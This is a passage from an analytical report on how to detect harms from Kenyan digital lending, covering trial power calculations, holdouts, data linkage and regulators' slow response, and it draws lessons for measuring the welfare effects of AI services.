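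Newer methods may help, such as the one in *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (2026), which ranks people's outcomes to test how large a share benefited or lost. A bigger trial won't settle the question by itself, because uncertainty about the effect on one person generally doesn't disappear as the trial grows, even though uncertainty about the average shrinks (*Individual Treatment Effect*, 2025).

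### Severe harm to a few people

Most trials are too small to detect a severe harm to a few people. The rule of thumb used above for the clinic trial gives the number needed in each group:

n = 16p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average of the two groups' rates of harm, and d is the difference between them. A trial of this size has an 80 percent chance of finding the difference at the 5 percent significance level. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up.

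Suppose that a service raises the share of its users who suffer some severe harm, such as losing a job, from 2 to 3 percent. The number of people needed depends heavily on how many in each group use the service:

| Who uses the service | Harm without access | Harm with access | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with access, nobody without | 2.00% | 3.00% | 3,900 |
| 34% with access, nobody without (as with Kutchova) | 2.00% | 2.34% | 29,400 |
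| 54% with access, 30% without (as with M-Shwari) | 2.30% | 2.54% | 65,600 |

People in the treatment group who don't use the service dilute the measured difference between the groups, as do people in the comparison group who get the service anyway. The number of participants needed rises with the square of this dilution, so if the difference is halved, the study needs four times as many.

The actual samples were much smaller. Brailovskaya and colleagues had survey answers from a total of about 4,000 people on both sides of the cutoff, and Bharadwaj and colleagues had answers from 4,136. If a simple trial had 2,000 people in each group and 34 percent of those with access borrowed, it could reliably detect a harm only if borrowing raised the rate of that harm among borrowers from 2 percent to more than 6 percent. A regression discontinuity needs even more people, because it has to estimate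 the slopes on both sides of the cutoff as well as the jump at the cutoff.

The clinic trial came closest to having enough patients, with about 4,700 in each group. But patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, which raises the number needed from 3,900 to roughly 5,900.

Evaluators can reduce the dilution by studying only people who have asked for the service. Björkegren and colleagues report that 85 percent of approved applicants in Nigeria took out a loan. If a lottery decided which applicants could borrow, and the losers couldn't get the same loan later, about 5,200 people per group would be enough to detect the rise from 2 to 3 percent among borrowers.

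### Effects on people without the service

These calculations assume that a service affects only the people who get it, which may be wrong for business advice as well as for AI in schools.

Suppose half of the traders in a town get an AI business adviser that tells them to cut prices. Each of them gains KES 300 a week in extra sales, but the price war costs every trader KES 200 a week, including those with the adviser. A trial within the town finds that traders with the adviser earn KES 300 a week more than traders without it, but the average trader is KES 50 a week worse off than before (half of 300, minus 200).

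Researchers can detect this by giving the adviser to randomly chosen towns and comparing them with towns that don't have it. This takes many more people than randomizing individuals, because neighbors tend to have similar outcomes. If researchers interview m people in each town and the correlation between neighbors' outcomes is ρ, they need 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many people. With 200 people per town and a correlation of only 0.02, that is about five times as many.

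A service can also make people worse off by becoming hard to avoid. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this with more than 1,000 American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. On average, TikTok users said they would need $55 to leave the platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. By the usual measure, TikTok was worth a lot to them. But they would have paid an average of $24 for all participating students at their university, including themselves, to leave together. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $6.

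The two questions use different counterfactuals. Let u(1, X) be the value to a student of using the app when a share X of other students use it, and u(0, X) the value of not using it. For a free app, the two measures are:

- individual surplus = u(1, X) − u(0, X)
- surplus from the product's existence = u(1, X) − u(0, 0)

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives u(0, X), if a world without the app counts as zero. For TikTok, this is −24 − 55 = −$79. Being off TikTok while everyone else is on it was about $79 worse for the average user than having no TikTok on campus. When the researchers asked people why they kept using an app they wished didn't exist, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

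The students had reason to answer honestly because the researchers would carry out some of their choices. But the campus-wide arrangement depended on recruiting two-thirds of a university's students, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about 45 percent. According to the 2024 version of the paper, only 57 percent of the people who began the TikTok survey and 46 percent of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study.

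The share of users in this position also depends on how researchers ask. In the policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (2026), 60 percent of TikTok users would pay for everyone to leave, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, 46 percent would pay for everyone to leave and 57 percent said they would prefer a world without it. Only 5 percent of people wanted a world without map apps, which suggests that the answers don't reflect a general dislike of phones.

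The welfare model for Kenya's interest-rate cap sets the value of not using the two lenders at zero, which is the weakness Bursztyn and colleagues describe. If savings groups shrank as their members moved to M-Shwari, people who didn't use M-Shwari would be worse off, and borrowers' choices would overstate M-Shwari's value. Nobody has shown that this happened in Kenya. In Nigeria, automatic approval led people to borrow less from friends, family and moneylenders, which may have relieved those lenders or weakened a source of help for everyone else.

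Taking a service away from one person also has different effects from taking it away from everybody. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* that people valued other social apps much more highly under a ban on TikTok than when only they had to leave it. Similarly, a trial that withholds ChatGPT from a few students is a poor guide to what would happen in a school where nobody has it.

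### Using lotteries to decide who gets access

In a random phase-in, a company introduces a service gradually and chooses by lottery who gets it first. Airtel came close to doing this by accident. It planned to open Kutchova to groups of customers in different weeks of July 2019, but the bank's money ran short when just under 27,000 of the roughly 44,000 eligible people had access. Brailovskaya and colleagues note that credit scores were very similar across the groups. If Airtel had drawn the groups by lottery, the about 17,000 people still waiting would have been a comparison group for borrowers at every credit limit. Choosing whole districts by lottery would also let researchers measure effects on people who don't borrow.

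The main cost of phasing in a service by lottery is the income the company loses while some customers wait. When money or staff are short, some people would have to wait for a useful service even without a lottery, and a lottery is at least as fair as an unexplained order. A phase-in can't detect harm that develops slowly, though, because the comparison ends when the last group gets the service.

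A company can instead run a lasting holdout, keeping a random group without the service for several years. The group can be fairly small if the outcome comes from records that cover everyone, because comparing it with a very large number of users halves the number of people it needs. The 29,400 people in the Kutchova example would become about 14,700, or 0.2 percent of M-Shwari's seven million active users, so the lender would lose little income. Keeping the group without credit is harder, since someone refused by M-Shwari can turn to Fuliza, and the holdout would then measure only the effect of adding M-Shwari to the other loans on offer.

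Withholding a service for years is harder to justify than withholding it for weeks, especially from people who don't know they are in a study. A lottery that refuses a few more applicants isn't obviously worse than the secret scores lenders already use to refuse people, but that is a weak defense if the loans turn out to help. A better defense is to tell customers that a lottery exists, review the evidence every few months and end the holdout once the benefit is clear. A holdout would be indefensible for a clinic tool that had been shown to save lives.

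**Randomized cutoffs.** A lender can also vary its minimum score at random, as the Nigerian lender did, to measure the effects on people well below the usual cutoff. According to the trial's *Pre-Analysis Plan*, that lender was already approving a random 4 percent of its customers, and it added another 4 percent who faced the usual cutoff.

The lender would lose money on extra applicants who default. The average first loan in the Nigerian study was about $15, so lending to 5,200 extra applicants would take about $78,000. Even if borrowers never repaid half of that, the loss of about $39,000 would be modest for a large lender.

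Lending to people the lender expects to default raises an ethical problem, because they may suffer for it. The lender could promise not to charge them late fees or report them to a credit bureau, but then the study couldn't measure the harm those penalties do. A lender could measure the harm of reporting separately by exempting a random selection of its existing defaulters from it. Nobody would be treated worse than under the current rules, and comparing the later jobs and loans of exempted and reported defaulters would show how much being reported harms them.

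### Finding defaulters and people who quit

Researchers can go back for the people a study lost, such as the defaulters missing from the main Tala results. Tracing all of them is expensive, but researchers can trace a random sample and give each person found more weight. In the M-Shwari study, 1,864 people were missing. To cancel the benefit among people who answered, approval would have had to make the missing people about 14 percentage points more likely to cut back. If interviewers had found 300 of them, half on each side of the cutoff, a simple comparison would have had a margin of error of about 11 points. That is precise enough to detect a 14-point harm most of the time, but not a smaller one.

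Field visits would cost far more than phone calls, and the bank didn't know where its customers lived. Phone surveys are expensive too. In Nigeria, each person who completed the interview received NGN 3,600 of airtime, almost two-thirds of the average first loan.

Defaulters may also mistake a researcher for a debt collector, and repeated calls could add to their distress. Researchers can limit the number of attempts and interview people without the lender's involvement. The consent form in the Nigerian trial stated that the lender would not see people's answers and that taking part would not affect its credit decisions.

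**Linked records.** Surveys miss much of what loan records show, such as the late fee in Malawi, so evaluators need both kinds of data on the same people. Linking to credit bureau files and employment records would also reveal harms outside the lender's business. These records cover people who never answer the phone, so they are the most realistic source of the large samples needed to detect rare harms.

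Sharing a lender's data with researchers takes mostly legal and technical work, including contracts, secure computers and careful matching of records. A lender worried about revealing its scoring model, as M-Shwari's bank was, could withhold the phone data used to compute the scores, because a regression discontinuity needs only each person's score and loan history from the lender.

Borrowers have a stronger objection, since they agreed to share their data to get a loan, not to take part in research. Asking for consent during the survey addresses this, but people in the worst trouble may refuse or never be reached. For rare harms, it would be better for an independent body to match the records without names and release only totals for large groups.

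### Setting limits on harm in advance

A study that finds no significant harm may have been too small to detect it. An evaluator can reverse the burden of proof by deciding before the trial how much harm would be acceptable, and then requiring the results to rule out anything worse.

Suppose the Nigerian trial had set the largest acceptable fall at 0.2 standard deviations for each welfare index and 10 percent for household spending. Automatic approval would have passed on mood, where the lower end of the confidence interval is +0.07, and on coping with recent shocks, where it is −0.14. It would have failed on the ability to cope with a future emergency (−0.26), on women's economic empowerment (−0.24) and on spending, where the interval includes a fall of 39 percent. Failing would mean only that the trial couldn't rule out a fall larger than the limit, but reporting this is still more informative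 than reporting no significant harm.

A company can use limits in the same way after launch by comparing users with a holdout group every month. Besides setting the limits in advance, it should choose which groups to check, as Otis and colleagues did when they registered a plan to compare weaker and stronger businesses. Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If a company tests a new group of customers each month at the 5 percent level, a harmless service has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring a p-value below about 0.004 each month lowers that chance to 5 percent, but the stricter test needs more people to detect the same harm.

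False alarms are also the main ethical objection, because suspending a useful service hurts the people who rely on it. Instead of shutting down after an alarm, a lender could stop accepting new borrowers, freeze credit limits and waive late fees while someone investigates, so existing customers would keep their access. Setting the harm limit that triggers an alarm requires a value judgment about how much harm to some people is acceptable for the sake of others. Companies already make that judgment when they launch a service without any such limit, and writing the number down lets borrowers and regulators dispute it.

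## Who holds the data, and who noticed

A regulator can check whether a lender is keeping to a limit on harm only if it can see the data. In Kenya, the parties with the best data on digital loans had little reason to look for harm in it, and those with more reason had to run phone surveys, take out test loans or ask lenders for records. The country's first law to license digital lenders took effect in December 2021, more than nine years after M-Shwari launched in November 2012, and it didn't cover M-Shwari.

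### What lenders and Safaricom could see

A lender knows what each customer borrowed, when she repaid and what she paid in fees, so it can find patterns that no single customer could. The Competition Authority of Kenya collected such records from several lenders for a market inquiry, which provides the best public view of them. Putman, Mazer and Blackmon (2021) analyzed the records, without naming the lenders, in *Report on the Competition Authority of Kenya Digital Credit Market Inquiry*.

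At one bank, 7.2 percent of loans went into default, but 36.2 percent of borrowers had defaulted at least once. The report presents both figures as shares of borrowers, but the first makes sense only as a share of loans. Customers there who had never paid a penalty paid an above-average price after their seventh loan, although a good record is supposed to make credit cheaper. The bank raised its prices partway through the period, which probably explains some of this.

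An analyst at the bank could have found both patterns in its database, but the bank had little to gain by publishing them. Customers who pay late can be profitable, as they were for Kutchova in Malawi, and evidence of harm can lead to regulation. Lenders also can't see whether a borrower skips meals or misses out on a job. When lenders gave researchers access, they could limit what the researchers saw, as M-Shwari's bank did, or publicize the favorable results, as Tala did in 2025.

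Safaricom could see more than any single lender, because most lenders pay out and collect through M-PESA. In principle, it could tell that a customer had received money from one app on Monday and used it to repay another on Tuesday. Putman and colleagues worried that phone companies could use this information to pick out rivals' best customers, and recommended rules against it. The same records could be used to study debt cycles, but Safaricom offers the largest digital loans together with its partner banks, so it would largely be studying its own customers. No such study seems to have appeared.

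### Credit bureaus with most of the loans missing

A credit bureau is supposed to have records of a person's borrowing across lenders, which individual lenders lack. FSD Kenya, a financial inclusion nonprofit, tested whether the bureaus had these records. Its testers borrowed from more than 20 lenders, and it then checked their credit files. According to its *Digital credit audit report* (2020), the testers repaid their first loans within five days and their second loans on the last possible day.

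The audit lists 41 loans. The three bureaus' files contained 30 entries for them, but would have contained 123 if every lender had reported every loan to all three. Banks had a legal duty to report all their loans, good and bad, but only NIC did. M-Shwari's two loans produced four of the six entries they should have, and KCB M-Pesa's single loan produced none. Other lenders had no duty to report, and most reported nothing, although Branch reported almost everything.

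A lender that reports a good customer to a credit bureau helps its rivals find her. The audit cites interviews in which 26 financial companies described their data as a valuable competitive asset. The bureaus sold reports and had reason to want more complete files, but they couldn't make lenders report all their loans. As a result, a lender checking an applicant often couldn't tell that she already owed money to other lenders, and a researcher using bureau data would have undercounted good loans more than bad ones.

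The files have improved since. Upadhyaya, Weitzberg and Bonyo report in *Digital credit providers, regulatory frameworks, and structural power* that the number of people with bureau profiles rose from 12 million to 19 million after the 2021 law, and that Fuliza began to share fuller data. But an interviewee told them that only five of the first 32 lenders licensed under the law were submitting full data.

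### A central bank without a mandate

The Central Bank of Kenya could order banks to hand over records, but its job was to keep banks sound. CGAP notes that the Central Bank had no mandate or unit for supervising how lenders treat customers. It had no authority over lenders that did not take deposits, such as Tala and Branch.

In 2017 Kenya's central bank worked with CGAP, FSD Kenya and the national statistics office on the country's first large phone survey devoted to digital credit. It reached 3,150 people from an earlier household survey and 5,445 recent borrowers whose phone numbers came from lenders. FSD Kenya paid for the survey firm's $80,000 contract, which came to less than $10 per interview. Some people refused to answer questions about income, and others suspected a scam.

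The survey found serious problems early. About 12 percent of digital borrowers said they had defaulted, and CGAP's *Kenya's Digital Credit Revolution Five Years On* reports that 20 percent had bought less food to repay. In May 2018, after discussing the results, the Treasury proposed a bill to create an authority that would supervise the conduct of all digital lenders, but Parliament didn't pass it.

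### The Competition Authority asks for the records

The Competition Authority enforces consumer protection rules as well as competition law, so it had a clearer reason to investigate. It also had some experience of changing Safaricom's behavior. OECD's *Market studies* describes an earlier inquiry after which Safaricom cut the price it charged competitors for access to its phone menus by 90 percent. In February 2020, after a public outcry, the Authority announced an inquiry into digital credit (The Star, *Competition Authority of Kenya seeks to regulate vast digital lending sector*, 2020).

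That April it asked lenders, licensed or not, for every transaction between January 2019 and March 2020. Eight lenders sent something, but the data were much less complete than the Authority had requested:

- Two small lenders sent only figures on their current loans.
- Another lender's records appeared to be missing transactions, so the researchers left them out of most of the analysis.
- The largest lender sent monthly totals instead of individual loans.

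The last gap was the most serious because the inquiry couldn't follow individual customers of the products that most people used. Judging from the monthly figures, that lender's two products accounted for about 92 percent of the loans in the analysis and 59 percent of the money lent. One was an overdraft launched in January 2019, which matches Fuliza.

The Authority's method was still an advance because it allowed customers to be matched across four lenders without identifying them. The Authority replaced each customer's phone number with a code that was the same in every lender's records, and Innovations for Poverty Action used the codes to do the analysis. It found that 6 percent of the four lenders' borrowers had accounts with more than one of them. In a separate phone survey, 33 percent of mobile borrowers said they had held several mobile loans at once before the pandemic. The two figures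 measure different things, but the gap suggests that the lenders' records missed much of the multiple borrowing.

The matched records provide mixed evidence on whether borrowing from several lenders is dangerous. At the bank described above, 28.9 percent of customers who had borrowed from another lender within 30 days of an earlier loan had defaulted at some point, compared with 36.2 percent of all its customers. People who default lose access to credit, so those who can keep borrowing are more likely to have repaid. Of the people who switched between lenders but never quickly took a second loan from the same one, 39.6 percent had defaulted at some point. The inquiry had no comparison group without the loans, so it could describe risky patterns but couldn't show what the loans had caused.

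### Warnings from outside

CGAP warned about digital credit early. By October 2016, its *Digital Credit in Kenya* had listed more than 20 products, some with annual rates above 500 percent, and warned that no lender could tell how many other loans a borrower had. Two years later, CGAP's *It's Time to Slow Digital Credit's Growth in East Africa* drew on Tanzanian records of more than 20 million loans made over 23 months. It urged donors to consider ending grants and cheap funding for digital credit, and to spend the money on helping regulators monitor it.

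CGAP's most alarming figure was that 85 percent of active loans in Tanzania were more than 90 days overdue. It calls for the same caution as the Kenyan ratio of 83 percent, because bad loans stay on the books while repaid loans leave. CGAP reports a default rate of 17 percent. If borrowers never repay that share of each month's lending, and 23 months of bad loans pile up, the formula used for the Kenyan ratio gives 0.17 × 23 ÷ (1 + 0.17 × 23), or about 80 percent. The 17 percent default rate is still very high, but it's much closer to a typical borrower's experience.

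Other evidence in the Tanzanian data was harder to dismiss. First-time borrowers were much more likely to default, and people who borrowed at 1 or 2 a.m. were the most likely to do so. CGAP's *How Regulators Can Foster More Responsible Digital Credit* adds that new customers often took a string of short, expensive loans before moving to longer, cheaper ones. But the warning rested on descriptive data, and nobody can now use those records to follow the same borrowers. CGAP wrote in a comment under the article that it had promised to erase them for confidentiality.

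Researchers who had a comparison group took longer to report results. The first welfare results for M-Shwari came out in February 2019, more than six years after its launch, and they showed no harm on average. Anyone who wanted causal evidence before acting would have waited until then and found no clear case for new rules, even though surveys had already found people cutting back on food.

Journalists were best at exposing lenders' cruelty, which no repayment record or welfare survey in this market was designed to find. Context's *'Silicon Savannah' Kenya targets loan apps abusing customer data* describes John Bigingi, a taxi driver who borrowed KES 8,200 from an app called iPesa. Just after the 14-day term ended, the lender threatened to call and message 50 of his contacts. It then phoned his brother and his wife, who hadn't known about the loan.

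But individual cases don't show how common such treatment is, and they can draw attention to the wrong lenders. Upadhyaya and colleagues found that Kenyan coverage focused on "rogue" apps, often foreign-owned, and seldom asked whether the banks' loans had some of the same problems. The Consumers Federation of Kenya did go to court over a bank product, challenging M-Shwari's exemption from the interest-rate cap, but lost.

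Borrowers were the first to know about the harm, but they had little to gain by reporting it. Kim and Duvendack (2025), in *Fintech for the poor?*, interviewed people in Nairobi's informal settlements, who said aggressive debt collection caused them mental distress. Complaining can mean admitting a debt to a spouse or an employer, and many people doubt it will help. In the inquiry's survey, only 8 percent of people who had received a suspicious call or message reported it to anyone.

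Once lenders needed licenses, borrowers' complaints to the Competition Authority rose from 67 to 355 in a year, according to Mwanaspoti's *Complaints about digital lenders jump five times*. Lenders may have behaved worse, or more people may have learned where to complain. With millions of borrowers, 355 complaints can't be used to measure harm, but an investigator could use them to decide where to start.

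### Nine years from launch to law

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2012 | Safaricom and CBA launch M-Shwari |
| October 2016 | CGAP's first warning is in circulation, and the Competition Authority requires lenders to show prices before a loan |
| 2017 | The phone survey finds widespread late payment |
| May 2018 | The Treasury proposes a conduct authority, which Parliament doesn't approve |
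| 2018 | CGAP publishes its Tanzanian findings |
| February 2019 | Researchers publish the first welfare results for M-Shwari |
| November 2019 | FSD Kenya completes its audit |
| February 2020 | The Competition Authority announces its inquiry |
| 2020 | A first bill to license digital lenders fails |
| April 2021 | Legislators propose a second bill |
| May 2021 | The Authority publishes the inquiry's findings |
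| December 2021 | The second bill becomes law on the 7th and takes effect on the 23rd |
| March 2022 | The central bank issues detailed rules |
| September 2022 | Lenders must apply for a license by the 17th, and the central bank grants the first ten |

The response took just under four years if the price disclosure rules, which also covered M-Shwari, count as its start. The licensing law took nine years and a month, and the first license took almost ten years. The law came more than five years after CGAP's first warning, so slow detection explains less than half of the delay in passing it.

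Licensing then moved slowly. By March 2024 the central bank had licensed 51 lenders out of 480 applicants, and the others could keep lending while they waited. Central Bank of Kenya's *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026) reports a total of 252 licenses in July 2026, from more than 800 applications. Sacco Review's *Digital lenders overtake microfinance banks with ksh 76.8bn in June 2025* reports that, while the central bank was processing applications, active accounts with licensed lenders rose from 2.4 million to 5.5 million in the 18 months to June 2025.

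The law left out the bank loans that make up most of the market, including M-Shwari and Fuliza. Upadhyaya and colleagues attribute this to the banks' and Safaricom's importance to the state. Banks paid between 24 and 36 percent of Kenya's corporate tax from 2019 to 2022, and Safaricom alone paid about a tenth. The government also pays social benefits and runs the Hustler Fund through M-PESA. Upadhyaya and colleagues found no sign that Safaricom or the banks had lobbied over the law. The app lenders did lobby, and Parliament dropped a minimum capital requirement for them.

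Their explanation is plausible but hard to test, because neither Safaricom nor the central bank gave them an interview. A simpler reason may account for much of the outcome. The central bank already supervised the banks, and the worst debt collectors were app lenders, so legislators may have believed they were closing the only gap. The Competition Authority had pointed out that a few banks did most of the lending and had recommended regular monitoring of lenders' transaction data, but Parliament acted on neither point.

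Political pressure sometimes changed digital credit before welfare research did. William Ruto became president in September 2022 after campaigning against the cost of credit and the blacklisting of borrowers. That month Safaricom and its partner banks halved Fuliza's daily charge on balances under KES 1,000. In November the central bank told banks to offer a discount of at least 50 percent on unpaid short-term mobile loans, to help 4.2 million people repair their credit records. These were the largest changes to bank-run digital credit in years, and no welfare study had recommended them.

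### AI services: logs without outcomes

Companies that offer AI services are in much the same position as the lenders. They hold a log of every message, but the results that matter usually appear elsewhere. In Turkey and the Chinese county, the schools held the exam scores, and researchers had to phone Penda Health's patients to learn whether they had recovered.

Logs contain especially little information about people who leave. Someone who stops using a chatbot may feel better, have switched to a competitor or be in a crisis. The lender Tala at least knew which of the customers who stopped using its service had defaulted.

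AI services also have no equivalent of a credit bureau. Kenya's bureaus had serious gaps, but they could sometimes show that a person owed money to three lenders. If a person spends an hour a day with each of three chatbots, each company sees only a moderate user and has no reason for concern, even if heavy use is harmful.

A shared file of people's conversations would be a much worse idea than a credit bureau, since people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a bank. Companies could instead adapt the Competition Authority's use of coded phone numbers. With users' consent, they could share only the hours each person spends, under a code that no analyst could trace to a name. The records of people who sign up with different email addresses wouldn't be matched, so the total would be an underestimate, as it was for Kenyan loans.

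The buyer of an AI service is often best placed to measure its effects. The University of Maryland, for example, held its students' grades, controlled access to the AI course assistant and stood to lose if students learned less. People who sign up for a chatbot on their own have no comparable institution to measure its effects on them.

When the company pays for the research, it can influence which outcomes the research focuses on. OpenAI's study of Penda's clinic tool focused on errors in clinicians' notes, while the trial that the Gates Foundation funded focused on patients' health.

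Regulators of AI can have the same kind of gap in their mandate as Kenya's central bank. Penda's tool, for example, fell outside the medical device regulator's authority.

The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. It treats software that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires providers to collect and analyze data on how it performs in use. But this monitoring is meant to check that the system still meets the Act's own requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight. A lender could pass with an accurate score and still leave its borrowers worse off, because the Act doesn't require a comparison with people who went without the loan. The Act also requires reports of serious incidents, such as deaths and serious damage to health or property, but a gradual fall in exam scores or a month of smaller meals wouldn't normally count.

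### Who should do the measuring

The best argument for making companies measure their users' welfare is that only they can run the experiment. A lender or chatbot company decides who gets access, and it can change the product as soon as it finds a problem. Outsiders can sometimes use a credit score cutoff or a staggered launch to measure a product's effects, but they depend on the company to tell them about it.

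The argument against relying on companies is that they choose what to measure and what to announce. Airtel could have found its undisclosed late fee in its own records, but outside researchers reported it. A legal duty to measure wouldn't solve this by itself, because a company could meet it by surveying satisfied customers.

An independent body could link records that no single company holds, which could make estimates much more precise. If it had matched all 156,000 M-Shwari customers near the cutoff to records of formal jobs or later loans, its sample would have been 38 times as large as the phone survey's. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the sample size, so a margin of 5.9 percentage points would have fallen to about one point. That might have been enough to detect some of the harm from default listing that the survey was too small to find. These records would still not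 have covered hunger, informal work and mood, which require interviews.

The cost would be small compared with the market, since the 2017 survey contract was worth about KES 8 million, while the lenders in the Competition Authority's analysis were lending about KES 44 billion a month. Privacy is a bigger concern, because a body that links data on loans and jobs would be a tempting target for hackers and for other parts of the government. But Kenyan borrowers' data is already spread among dozens of lenders, and FSD Kenya found that one of them, Tala, kept customers' data after they deleted the app. An independent body could hold coded records under a law that limits their use, and keep them long enough to study harms that develop slowly. CGAP could not do this with the Tanzanian data because it had agreed to erase it.

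An independent body also needs the power to demand data. In the Competition Authority's inquiry, the lender that made nine in ten of the loans sent only totals. Political independence matters as much, because a government that relies on Safaricom for taxes and payments may not want to publish bad news about the company's loans. A university consortium with a legal right to the records might be better placed than a ministry, though it would rely on regulators to act on its findings.

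The most workable arrangement would have companies above a certain size run the holdouts, while the independent body chooses the outcomes in advance, links the records, traces people who dropped out and publishes the results. Small lenders and AI start-ups would be exempt from the experiments, because the cost could keep them out of the market and they have too few users for the experiments to detect much. They would still have to report what they charge and how many people complain, since some small apps were among the worst offenders. In one of the FSD Kenya audit's tests, an app charged KES 250 to register and then lent KES 150.
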